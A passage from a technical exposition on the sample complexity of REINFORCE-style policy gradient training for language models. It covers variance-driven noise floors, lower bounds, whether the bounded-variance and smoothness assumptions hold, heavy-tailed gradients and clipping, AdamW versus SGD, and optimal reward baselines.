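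Variance enters the proof only here. On average, a noisy estimate points in the right direction but makes the step longer than an exact gradient would, and the extra length can reduce the improvement from the step when the objective is curved.

Putting the pieces together gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta_{t+1})\big]\ge J(\theta_t)+\eta\Big(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\lVert\nabla J(\theta_t)\rVert^2-\frac{L\eta^2\sigma^2}{2B}.$$

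If $\eta\le1/L$, the factor in parentheses is at least $\tfrac12$, so the expected gain from one update is at least $\tfrac\eta2\lVert\nabla J(\theta_t)\rVert^2$ minus a noise term.

The last step adds up these inequalities for $t=0,\dots,T-1$. The intermediate values of $J$ cancel, and the total improvement can't exceed $\Delta$, so

$$\frac\eta2\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla J(\theta_t)\rVert^2\big]\le\Delta+\frac{TL\eta^2\sigma^2}{2B}.$$

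Dividing by $\eta T/2$ gives the guarantee:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla J(\theta_t)\rVert^2\big]\le\frac{2\Delta}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta L\sigma^2}{B}.$$

Large gradients can't persist because each update with a large gradient increases the reward on average, and the reward can increase by at most $\Delta$ in total.

### The noise floor

The first term of the bound shrinks as training continues, but the second does not depend on $T$, so with a constant step size the bound never falls below $\eta L\sigma^2/B$. Even where the true gradient is nearly zero, noise in the estimates keeps the parameters moving. The guaranteed gain from an update exceeds the penalty for noise only while the squared gradient norm is above $\eta L\sigma^2/B$.

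This is a real effect, as a one-dimensional example shows. Take $J(\theta)=-\tfrac L2\theta^2$, whose maximum is at 0, and noise of variance $\sigma^2/B$ at every $\theta$. Each update multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta L$ and adds noise of variance $\eta^2\sigma^2/B$. Shrinkage and noise eventually balance, and from then on the mean squared gradient is

$$\frac{\eta L}{2-\eta L}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{B}.$$

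For small step sizes this is half of the floor in the bound, and at $\eta=1/L$ it equals the floor. A trainer can lower the floor by reducing $\eta$, which slows progress, or by increasing $B$, which requires more computation per update.

### Counting responses

The best step size balances the two terms. To guarantee a mean squared gradient of at most $\varepsilon^2$, we set each term to $\varepsilon^2/2$. The second then gives $\eta=\varepsilon^2B/(2L\sigma^2)$, and the first gives $T=4\Delta/(\eta\varepsilon^2)$. The total number of responses is

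$$BT=\frac{8\Delta L\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

This is the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ sample complexity of REINFORCE. The bound requires $\eta\le1/L$, which holds when $B$ is at most $2\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$. Ghadimi and Lan's result has the same leading term, with the same constant 8. They write the rate as $1/\varepsilon^2$ because their $\varepsilon$ bounds the squared norm of the gradient, not the norm.

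Take $\Delta=1$, $L=10$, $\sigma^2=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ as illustrative values. The formula gives $8\cdot1\cdot10\cdot100/0.0001$, or 80 million responses. With batches of 1,000, the costs are:

| Setting | Step size | Updates | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.005 | 80,000 | 80 million |
| $\varepsilon$ halved to 0.05 | 0.00125 | 1,280,000 | 1.28 billion |
| $\sigma^2$ halved to 50 | 0.01 | 40,000 | 40 million |

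Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of updates required by 16. The squared target falls to a quarter, so the noise floor must also fall to a quarter, which takes a step size four times smaller. Steps of that size need four times as many updates to travel the same distance, and the lower target requires another factor of four. Halving $\sigma^2$ allows steps twice as large and so halves the number of updates. This saving is proportional to the reduction in variance, so it can't offset a much stricter target. To halve $\varepsilon$ with the original number of updates, a trainer would have to reduce $\sigma^2$ to a sixteenth of its value, or about 6.

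These numbers depend on the units of the parameters. Rescaling every parameter by the same factor changes $L$, $\sigma^2$ and $\varepsilon$, but not $L\sigma^2/\varepsilon^4$. A gradient norm of 0.1 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how the model is parameterized.

With exact gradients and a step size of $1/L$, the same proof shows that $2\Delta L/\varepsilon^2$ updates are enough, which is 2,000 in the example. Estimating one gradient to within a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ takes $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ responses, here 10,000. The total number of responses needed with noisy gradients is the product of these two numbers, up to a factor of 4. Paczolay, Papini and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, give a short proof of the same bound that uses this product directly. They fix the step size at $1/L$, average $2\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$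 estimates per update and run $4\Delta L/\varepsilon^2$ updates. In the example, that is 4,000 updates with 20,000 responses each, again 80 million responses in total.

Both schedules depend on $\Delta$, $L$ or $\sigma^2$, which trainers rarely know. Ghadimi and Lan show that overestimating $L$ by a factor of up to $\sqrt T$ preserves the rate at which the bound shrinks, though the constants can become much worse. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to a GRPO-style method for language models with $\eta=1/\sqrt T$. For plain stochastic gradient ascent with one response per update, that step size makes the bound $(2\Delta+L\sigma^2)/\sqrt T$. In the example, reducing this to $\varepsilon^2$ takes about 10 billion responses, 125 times as many as with the best step size.

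To fit a practical algorithm to the premises of the convergence guarantee, Ichihara and colleagues treat the whole response as one action, assume that all responses have the same length, and leave out clipping. They also assume that the group standard deviation by which GRPO divides is independent of the gradient's direction. They acknowledge that both come from the same responses, which can introduce a small bias, and present the result as support for an idealized version of their method.

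### An average over the run, not the final model

The left side of the guarantee is an average over all $T$ updates, so it does not bound the gradient at the last one. Ghadimi and Lan therefore return one of the visited parameter vectors, chosen at random. With a constant step size, each vector is equally likely to be chosen, so the expected squared gradient norm at the returned vector equals the average in the bound. Picking the vector with the smallest gradient would be at least as good, but the trainer can't observe true gradients and would have to estimate them with more samples.

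The guarantee is also an average over hypothetical repetitions of training. For a single run, Markov's inequality gives a probability of at most $1/\lambda$ that the squared gradient norm exceeds $\lambda$ times the bound. Being 90% sure of meeting the target therefore requires a bound ten times smaller than the target. Since the optimized bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{BT}$, that takes 100 times as many responses.

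Ghadimi and Lan reduce the number of samples needed for high reliability by repeating the training. Each run has at most a one-in-two chance of exceeding twice its bound, so the chance that $k$ independent runs all do so is at most $2^{-k}$, or about 3% for five runs. The trainer then estimates the gradient at each run's output from fresh samples and keeps the output with the smallest estimate. The number of training samples grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, although the final comparison needs additional samples.

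### Why the proof needs the trace

The proof uses the trace of the covariance matrix because the smoothness inequality subtracts $\tfrac L2$ times the squared length of the step. Errors in every coordinate add to that squared length, and the expected sum of the squared errors is the trace. The largest eigenvalue (the variance in the noisiest direction) and the largest variance of any one coordinate are therefore not enough for the proof.

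The difference matters in high dimensions. In the two-token toy model, the errors in the two coordinates are always equal, so all the noise lies along one direction, and the largest eigenvalue and the trace are both $\tfrac3{32}$. Adding 1,000 of the ignored tokens from the earlier example raises the trace, and so the mean squared length of the error, more than 600-fold to about 62.6. The noise would seem barely changed to someone who looked only at the largest eigenvalue, which remains $\tfrac3{32}$, or at the variance of any single coordinate, which is at most $\tfrac1{16}$. In general, the trace can be as large as the largest eigenvalue times the number of parameters, which is in the billions for a language model.

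The same example shows how much the trace can overstate the harm from noise. The expected reward $J=p_1p_2$ does not depend on the parameters of the ignored tokens, so random movement in those parameters can't lower it. The bound still includes their full variance, because the only fact about curvature the proof uses is that it is at most $L$ in every direction. If the matrix of second derivatives $H$ were known, the loss from noise in a small step would be about $-\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H\operatorname{Cov}(\hat g_t))$, which weights the noise in each direction by the curvature in that direction. The bound instead uses $\tfrac{L\eta^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(\hat g_t)$, as if the curvature were $L$ in every direction. When most of the noise lies in flat directions, training can do much better than the guarantee.

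### Lower bounds

A better algorithm might seem able to avoid the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ cost. Arjevani and colleagues proved that in the worst case none can, if it relies only on these premises. In their setting, an algorithm chooses a $\theta$ and receives the exact value of the objective there, together with one unbiased gradient estimate of variance at most $\sigma^2$. The algorithm may use randomness and everything it has received so far. Provided that $\varepsilon$ is small enough relative to $\sqrt{\Delta L}$, for every such algorithm there is an $L$-smooth objective with initial gap at most $\Delta$ on which it needs at least

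$$c\,\frac{\Delta L\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4}$$

queries, where $c$ is a fixed constant.

The hard objective has on the order of $\Delta L/\varepsilon^2$ coordinates arranged in a chain, and its gradient norm stays above $\varepsilon$ until the algorithm has moved all of them away from zero. An exact gradient reveals only the next coordinate, so the algorithm must work through them one by one even without noise. Arjevani and colleagues put all the noise into that next coordinate. With probability $p$ the estimate contains the gradient's true value there multiplied by $1/p$, and otherwise it contains zero, so the mean stays correct.

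This is much like REINFORCE on a hard problem, and in both cases the variance is proportional to $(1-p)/p$. If the variance can be at most $\sigma^2$, $p$ can be as small as about $\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$, so each coordinate takes about $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries to appear. Multiplying by the length of the chain gives the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rate.

The upper and lower bounds scale the same way, but their constants differ. For the class of algorithms that includes stochastic gradient descent, multiplying out the constants in the proof gives $c\approx1.6\times10^{-8}$ in the lower bound, against 8 in the upper bound. With the example's values, the lower-bound formula gives less than one response, so it doesn't show that 80 million are necessary. It does rule out a general method for which the number of responses needed grows more slowly than $\varepsilon^{-4}$ on every problem that satisfies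 the premises.

Faster rates require further assumptions. Arjevani and colleagues note that for convex minimization problems, the best possible complexity is the sum of the noiseless complexity and the estimation complexity instead of their product. A different assumption, that gradient estimates at nearby parameters differ little when they share the same randomness, lowers the exponent from 4 to 3.

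These results concern abstract functions, but a policy's expected reward has more structure. In October 2026, Paczolay and colleagues extended the lower bound to a form of policy optimization. In their model, the learner chooses $\theta$ and sees only the rewards and scores from the resulting episode. They embed Arjevani and colleagues' hard problem in such an episode. The policy's first action is a normally distributed number with variance 1 and mean $f(\theta,Z)$, where $f$ is a random function that averages to the hard objective and $Z$ is the hidden randomness. The reward is the action minus its mean, which is pure noise $\xi$. The score is $\xi\,\nabla f(\theta,Z)$, so dividing it by the reward gives exactly the noisy gradient from the abstract problem. A second reward, which depends on $\theta$, makes the expected return equal to the hard objective. Any algorithm that found an ε-stationary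 point here with fewer than order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ episodes would contradict the earlier theorem.

The construction depends on two features that ordinary reinforcement learning lacks. Its rewards depend directly on the policy's parameters, whereas a checker scores the text of a response regardless of which parameters produced it. It also hides states and actions, whereas someone training a language model sees the prompt and every sampled token, and can compute the response's probability under any other version of the policy. Some variants of REINFORCE use these probabilities to reweight old responses and reach $\varepsilon^{-3}$ under additional assumptions. Paczolay and colleagues state that their lower bounds do not apply to the ordinary setting. For language models, then, $8\Delta L\sigma^2/\varepsilon^4$ responses are enough if the premises hold, but no one has shown that the number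 must grow as $\varepsilon^{-4}$.

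## Does the bounded-variance assumption hold for language models?

The gradient variance of a language model is finite at any single $\theta$. A cap on response length leaves finitely many possible responses, and softmax gives every token a positive probability, so each response has a finite score. With finitely many prompts and finite rewards, $\sigma^2$ is an average of finitely many finite numbers. But the assumption requires one number that bounds the variance at every $\theta$, including values that no training run will reach.

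Two conditions are enough. Suppose that rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in size and that the mean squared score length is at most $M$ at every $\theta$. Then

$$\sigma^2\le\mathbb{E}\big[R^2\lVert S\rVert^2\big]\le R_{\max}^2M.$$

*A general sample complexity analysis of vanilla policy gradient* (Yuan, Gower and Lazaric, 2021) proves this implication for reinforcement learning in general. An automatic checker that awards 0 or 1 meets the first condition. Whether the second holds depends on how the parameters determine the probabilities.

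### Policies with a bounded score

The simplest case is a *tabular softmax* policy, which has a separate logit for each prompt-response pair. He and Zhou (2025) derive its constants in *On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization*. The score has the same form as a single token's logit gradient, with whole responses in place of tokens. Its squared length never exceeds 2, and its mean squared length is at most $1-1/N_y$, where $N_y$ is the number of possible responses. The matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability has norm at most 1.

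He and Zhou subtract the expected reward before multiplying by the score, so their reward factor can be as large as $2R_{\max}$ and their second moment as large as $4R_{\max}^2(1-1/N_y)$. Using the raw reward removes the factor of 4. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\sigma^2$ is then below 1 and $L$ below 2 at every $\theta$, and the convergence guarantee with $\varepsilon=0.1$ needs at most $8\cdot1\cdot2\cdot1/0.0001 = 160{,}000$ responses. But a table for responses of 1,000 tokens would need $10^{5000}$ parameters per prompt.

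A *log-linear* policy shares parameters between responses by computing each response's logit as the dot product of $\theta$ and that response's fixed feature vector. Its score is the sampled response's feature vector minus the average feature vector under the policy. If no feature vector is longer than $b$, the mean squared length of the score is at most $b^2$.

A language model comes close to this case if the trainer updates only its output layer. The logits are then $Wh$, where $W$ is the matrix being trained and $h$ is the vector that the frozen layers compute from the text so far. The squared length of a token's score is $\lVert h\rVert^2$ times the squared norm of its logit gradient. The second factor averages at most 1, so the product averages at most $\lVert h\rVert^2$. Because token scores are uncorrelated, the squared length of the score for a response of $n$ tokens averages at most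 $n$ times the largest $\lVert h\rVert^2$. If $h$ has 4,096 coordinates with a mean square of 1 and responses have 1,000 tokens, then $M$ is finite, at about 4.1 million.

### Training every layer

When all layers train, the chain rule multiplies the logit gradient by the *Jacobian* of the network, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters. The logit gradient remains bounded, but the Jacobian can grow without bound because the derivative with respect to one layer contains the weights of other layers as factors.

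The bounded-variance assumption fails even for a model with two parameters. Let the model succeed with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-uv})$, where $u$ and $v$ stand for the weights of two consecutive layers, and let success earn a reward of 1 and failure 0. At $u=0$, the success probability is $\tfrac12$ for every $v$. The REINFORCE gradient estimate is then $(v/2,0)$ after a success and zero after a failure, so its variance is $v^2/16$. This is 625 at $v=100$ and grows without limit as $v$ does. Smoothness also fails, because the second derivative of $J$ with respect to $u$ is $v^2p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which is unbounded.

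A theorem about transformers therefore has to restrict the parameters. A continuous function has a maximum on a closed and bounded region, so if the network is smooth enough, both $\sigma^2$ and $L$ are finite there. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that neural-network policies may violate the score bound without such a restriction. One way to enforce it is projection, which Xu, Gao and Gu use in *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019). After each update, their algorithm moves $\theta$ to the nearest point of an allowed convex set. At the boundary of the set, the gradient may point outward and never become small, so they measure progress by the projected step divided by the learning rate. This equals the gradient when the projection changes nothing.

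Language-model trainers rarely project the parameters onto a bounded set, but if no update uses a gradient longer than $c$, the parameters after $T$ updates lie within $T\eta c$ of where they started. Some finite $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance within that ball, but it may grow with $T$, and the theorem requires a constant.

Other analyses assume the bound outright. *OBLR-PO* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025), which develops a convergence theory for language-model reinforcement learning, takes the largest squared score length over all $\theta$ for each prompt and response, and assumes that the integral of this quantity over prompts and responses is finite. As written, the integral does not weight responses by their probability. For a tabular softmax, the largest squared score length is 2 for every response, so the bound would be twice the number of possible responses.

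### The ABC condition

Yuan and colleagues replace bounded variance with a weaker premise that allows the noise to depend on how well the policy is doing. For some constants $A$, $B'$ and $C$, the batch estimate must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\hat g\rVert^2\big]\le2A\,(J^*-J(\theta))+B'\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2+C.$$

(They write $B$ for the second constant, which here denotes the batch size.) Bounded variance is the special case $A=0$, $B'=1$ and $C=\sigma^2/B$.

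The extra terms matter when noise grows with distance from the optimum. If $J(\theta)=-\tfrac L2\theta^2$ as before, but the noise has variance $k\theta^2$, then no finite $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance for every $\theta$. The ABC condition still holds, with $A=k/L$, $B'=1$ and $C=0$, because $k\theta^2$ equals $2k/L$ times the gap $J^*-J$. Bayesian linear regression on random subsets of the data has this kind of noise.

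The $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rate survives. Putting the condition into the third step of the convergence proof, and writing $\delta_t$ for the expected gap after $t$ updates, gives

$$\delta_{t+1}\le(1+LA\eta^2)\,\delta_t-\eta\Big(1-\frac{LB'\eta}{2}\Big)\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla J(\theta_t)\rVert^2\big]+\frac{L\eta^2C}{2}.$$

The new factor $1+LA\eta^2$ lets the gap grow a little at each update. Over $T$ updates, this growth compounds to a factor of at most $e\approx2.7$ if $\eta\le1/\sqrt{LAT}$. A step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ satisfies this condition, and the bound on the squared gradient still shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. With $A>0$, the guarantee covers the smallest expected squared gradient during the run instead of the plain average.

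The ABC condition helps less for language models than it seems to. If $J$ is $L$-smooth, a step of $\nabla J/L$ raises it by at least $\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2/(2L)$, and it can't rise above $J^*$, so $\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2\le2L(J^*-J)$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap $J^*-J$ is at most 1, so the right side of the ABC condition is at most $2A+2LB'+C$. The ABC condition therefore implies a bounded second moment and admits no new policies in this setting, though it can give better constants. In the two-outcome model, it holds with $A=\tfrac18$ and $B'=C=0$, so the bound on the second moment goes to zero as the policy approaches perfect success.

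It also fails in the two-layer example, where the second moment of a single estimate is exactly $1/p$ times the squared gradient. If $p$ stays fixed at a small value while $v$ grows, both the second moment and the squared gradient become arbitrarily large, so no fixed $B'$ works for every $p$.

### Heavy tails and gradient clipping

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* when extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. The usual model is a power law, $\Pr(\lVert g\rVert>x)\approx Kx^{-\beta}$ for large $x$. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) describes this pattern as common in the gradient norms of large neural networks. If $\beta$ lies between 1 and 2, the mean exists but the variance is infinite.

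The guarantee then fails, because $\eta L\sigma^2/B$ is infinite for every positive step size and every batch size. Averaging over more responses still reduces the error, but more slowly. For $\beta=1.5$, the typical error of a batch average shrinks as $B^{-1/3}$ instead of $B^{-1/2}$, so reducing it tenfold takes 1,000 times as many responses instead of 100.

Gradient-norm clipping shortens any gradient estimate longer than a threshold $c$ to length $c$ while keeping its direction. (PPO's clipping is a different operation, which acts on importance weights.) The second moment of a clipped estimate is therefore at most $c^2$, however heavy the tail of the original distribution. Clipping also introduces bias, because it removes more from long estimates than from short ones.

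That bias can reverse the direction of the average update. Suppose the two-outcome model succeeds with probability 0.2 and earns 1 for success and 0.5 for failure. The gradient estimate is 0.8 after a success and −0.1 after a failure, with a mean of 0.08. Clipping each response's estimate at 0.1 reduces the 0.8 to 0.1 and changes the mean to −0.06, so training would, on average, make success less likely. Trainers usually clip the average over a batch instead, which is safer because in a large batch that average is close to 0.08, and clipping at 0.1 rarely changes it.

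Convergence theory controls the bias by raising the threshold as the target gets stricter. Suppose $\mathbb{E}[\lVert g\rVert^q]\le K_q$ for some $q$ between 1 and 2. Clipping each response's estimate at $c$ then causes a bias of at most $K_q/c^{\,q-1}$ and leaves a second moment of at most $K_qc^{\,2-q}$. Choosing $c$ to make the bias comparable to $\varepsilon$, and then averaging until the random error is too, takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-q/(q-1)}$ responses. Since about $2\Delta L/\varepsilon^2$ updates are needed, the total grows as

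$$\varepsilon^{-\left(2+\frac{q}{q-1}\right)}.$$

The exponent is 4 at $q=2$, as before, but 5 at $q=1.5$ and 8 at $q=1.2$.

Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, achieve the same estimation cost with a more careful form of clipping. They compute three independent gradient estimates, take their geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all three) as a center, and clip only the deviation of a fourth estimate from that center. One extreme estimate can't move the center far, and clipping barely changes an ordinary large gradient. Their method samples from a distribution over parameters rather than maximizing a reward.

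### Evidence on gradient tails

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have estimated a tail exponent for the gradients of language-model reinforcement learning. The closest measurements come from other kinds of training. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) finds that gradient noise is heavy-tailed when a small GPT model is pre-trained on web text, and that the norm of the noise grows in proportion to the gradient norm. Sahin and colleagues find heavy tails in supervised fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to a language model.

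Neither result transfers automatically to REINFORCE, which multiplies the score by a reward. A learned reward model can produce outliers that a checker can't. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) examines this risk in GRPO training with four responses per prompt, but makes the rewards heavy-tailed artificially, by a power transformation or by adding noise. GRPO's normalization limits the effect, because no normalized reward in a group of $G$ can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in absolute value. In a group of four, if three rewards are equal and the fourth is enormous, the fourth becomes 1.73 and the others become −0.58.

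Direct observations of gradients provide only suggestive evidence. *VCRL* (2025), which selects prompts by the variance of their rewards, shows frequent large spikes in GRPO's gradient norm on Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. But changes in the norm during a run reflect changes in the model and prompts as well as sampling noise, so they can't establish how heavy the gradient distribution's tail is at a fixed $\theta$. He and colleagues also found that squared deviation grew roughly in proportion to response length on two further questions and in the 14th layer. If that relation held for all responses, the length cap would bound the squared deviation and rule out a power-law tail that continues indefinitely. However, they sampled only 128 responses per question, so an event that happens once in a thousand responses would have only a 12% chance of appearing in a question's sample.

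The gradient variance can't be infinite here at a fixed $\theta$, for the reason given at the start. Paczolay and colleagues show that importance weights on reused responses can have infinite variance for some policies. In practice, even a finite $\sigma^2$ could come mostly from responses so rare that a typical batch contains none. To test this, one could freeze a model, record the gradient norms of tens of thousands of individual responses, and fit the tail of their distribution.

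### Smoothness, Adam and normalized rewards

A common relaxation of smoothness lets the curvature grow with the gradient. Sahin and colleagues replace $L$ with $L_0+L_1\lVert\nabla J\rVert^\gamma$, where $0<\gamma\le1$ and the norm is the largest along the path between the two points. They cite studies that observed such growth in language modeling. To handle it, they divide the step size by $1+\omega\lVert\nabla J\rVert^\gamma$ for some constant $\omega$. When $\gamma=1$, this limits the length of each gradient step to at most $\eta/\omega$, much as clipping does. The relaxation does not cover the two-layer example, where the curvature at a fixed $p$ grows as the square of the gradient, so the bounded region is still necessary.

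The proof also covers an algorithm that few trainers use. Most use AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradient, $m$, and of its coordinatewise square, $v$, and moves each parameter by $\eta m/\sqrt v$ (apart from small corrections). The average $m$ contains gradients from earlier policies, and dividing by $\sqrt v$ changes the direction of the step. On the first update, AdamW moves every parameter by about $\eta$ in the direction given by the sign of its estimated gradient. With one response per batch, the model with rewards of 1 and 0.5 would move the wrong way 80% of the time.

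The proof would still apply to AdamW if there were no momentum and $v$ changed slowly enough to count as fixed. Dividing each coordinate's gradient by $\sqrt v$ would then be the same as plain gradient ascent on parameters rescaled by $v^{1/4}$, with $L$, $\sigma^2$ and $\varepsilon$ measured on the new scale. AdamW has momentum and a changing $v$, so this is only an approximation.

Experiments suggest that the plain method is at least workable. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained three models on mathematics with GRPO and compared AdamW with plain stochastic gradient steps (SGD). The mean scores over six benchmarks were:

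| Model | Response limit | AdamW | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3K tokens | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8K tokens | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3K tokens | 46.0 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8K tokens | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3K tokens | 29.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8K tokens | 27.6 | 29.6 |

Most of the gaps are small, and two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the table suggests roughly equal performance rather than an advantage for SGD. SGD also needed a much larger learning rate.

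Mukherjee and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the spread of $\sqrt v$ across parameters was about 22 times smaller than in supervised fine-tuning, so Adam would have less to equalize. However, this is the absolute spread, and the values themselves were also smaller. Adam's effect depends on the spread relative to those values. The second is that a new gradient was almost perpendicular to the accumulated momentum, with a cosine similarity of −0.007, compared with 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning. They attribute this to the changing policy, but noise would produce the same pattern, since independent errors in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular even if the true gradient stays the same.

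Group-normalized rewards cause a different mismatch. Huang, Sheng and Zheng assume that the reference value does not depend on the sampled response, and they say that GRPO and PPO violate this. GRPO also changes the objective by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a large group, this multiplies the gradient of a prompt's success probability $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. The update is then a nearly unbiased estimate of the gradient of that function's average over prompts, not of $\nabla J$. A convergence theorem could still guarantee a point where the gradient of the new objective is small, but $\nabla J$ need not be small there when prompts compete for the same parameters.

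### A finite variance can still be too large

The guarantee is informative only if it promises a smaller gradient than the one at the start of training. For $N$ responses this requires

$$N>\frac{8\Delta L\sigma^2}{\lVert\nabla J(\theta_0)\rVert^4}.$$

The two-outcome model satisfies every premise, with $L=0.097$ and a variance that never exceeds 0.106. Starting from a success probability of 0.01, where the gradient is 0.0099, the formula still gives 8.4 million responses. Actual training takes far fewer. With a step size of 1 and one response per update, only successes move $\theta$, and the first takes 100 responses on average. Adding up the expected waiting times gives about 165 responses to pass 50% success and about 270 to reach 99%, where the gradient is back to 0.0099. The theorem's bound is so loose because it has to hold for every objective with the same constants.

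For the language model with a trainable output layer, the bounds were $\sigma^2\le4.1$ million and, by the same reasoning, $L\le8.2$ million. If a single choice between two tokens decides the reward, the gradient norm is at most $\tfrac14\sqrt2\cdot64$, or about 23. After a million responses, the guaranteed limit on the root-mean-square gradient norm is still about 128, which is higher than the norm can ever be. Lowering that limit below 23 would take about a billion responses, or a $\sigma^2$ of roughly 4,000, a thousandth of the bound. The true variance may well be that low, because the bound treats every token as maximally uncertain, but confirming this requires measuring the variance during the actual run.

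## Baselines: subtracting an expected reward

The cheapest way to lower $\sigma^2$ is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward before multiplying by the score. The single-response estimator becomes

$$g_b=(R-b)\,S.$$

When a checker gives a reward of 0 or 1, REINFORCE without a baseline raises the probability of correct responses and gets no gradient from incorrect ones. Subtracting a baseline between 0 and 1 gives incorrect responses a negative weight, so the updates also push their probability down.

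### Why the expected gradient stays the same

Suppose that, once the prompt $x$ is fixed, $b$ is independent of the response whose score it multiplies. It may still depend on the prompt, on earlier training steps and on other responses. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[b\,S\mid x]=\mathbb{E}[b\mid x]\;\mathbb{E}[S\mid x]=0,$$

because the score has mean zero for every prompt. Hence $\mathbb{E}[g_b]=\mathbb{E}[RS]=\nabla J$. The baseline doesn't have to be a good prediction of the reward. A value of 1,000 would leave the expected gradient correct and make the variance enormous.

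It matters that $b$ is independent of the sampled response, because if $b$ were the response's own reward, the estimate would always be zero. When each token has its own baseline, that baseline may also depend on the text before the token, since each token's score has mean zero given that text.

Williams knew that baselines do not bias the gradient estimate, but he found "no basis for choosing" among them, as Weaver and Tao (2013) recall in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In that paper, which first appeared in 2001, they proposed choosing the baseline that minimizes the estimate's variance.

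### The baseline with the least variance

For a fixed prompt, expanding the square gives

$$\sigma^2(b)=\mathbb{E}\big[R^2\lVert S\rVert^2\big]-2b\,\mathbb{E}\big[R\lVert S\rVert^2\big]+b^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S\rVert^2\big]-\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2.$$

This is a parabola in $b$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the minimum:

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\lVert S\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S\rVert^2\big]}.$$

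The best baseline is therefore a weighted average of rewards, in which each response counts in proportion to its squared score length. Responses with long scores count most because the score multiplies any error in the baseline. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version and showed what a different choice costs:

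$$\sigma^2(b)=\sigma^2(b^*)+\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S\rVert^2\big]\,(b-b^*)^2.$$

With nonnegative rewards, a baseline lowers the variance if it lies between 0 and $2b^*$ and raises it if it lies outside that range.

A baseline of this kind cannot reduce the variance from sampling prompts, because it leaves each prompt's expected gradient unchanged. In the earlier example with two prompts and a success probability of $\tfrac12$ on each, a baseline of $\tfrac12$ removes the variance of $\tfrac1{16}$ from sampling responses but leaves the $\tfrac1{32}$ from sampling prompts.

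### When the mean reward is optimal

Most implementations use an estimate of the mean reward instead of $b^*$. The difference between the two is

$$b^*-\mathbb{E}[R]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(R,\lVert S\rVert^2\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S\rVert^2\big]},$$

so the mean is optimal only if reward and squared score length are uncorrelated. Papers often omit this condition. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, for example, write that the true expected reward for a prompt is the baseline that minimizes variance. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, credit Weaver and Tao with showing that the best constant is the average return, although they acknowledge elsewhere that the optimum depends on the score.

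Weaver and Tao proved that the average reward is the best constant baseline, but for a different problem. Their learner acts forever and tries to raise its long-run average reward, and the theorem holds in the limit where distant rewards count as much as immediate ones. Each action's score then multiplies a long stream of later rewards, most of which have little to do with that action, so the correlation between the score's size and the rewards fades. In a three-state test problem, the best constant rose from about 0.6 times the average reward to almost exactly the average as they increased the weight on distant rewards. A complete response can be treated as a single action with an immediate reward, and in that case their optimality condition gives the weighted average instead. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) makes the same correction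 for language models.

Zhou and colleagues explicitly assume the missing condition and point to the practical success of methods that use expected rewards as baselines. That success shows that the mean is a useful baseline, but not that it is the best one.

### The two-outcome model with a baseline

In the two-outcome model, the estimate is $(1-b)(1-p)$ after a success and $bp$ after a failure. The two values differ by $1-p-b$, so

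$$\sigma^2(b)=p(1-p)(1-p-b)^2.$$

With no baseline, this is the familiar $p(1-p)^3$. With the mean reward $p$ as the baseline it is $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$, and with $b=1-p$ it is zero. The table gives the variance divided by the squared gradient:

| Success probability $p$ | No baseline | Baseline $p$ | Baseline $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 97 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.3 | 0 |
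| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 97 | 0 |

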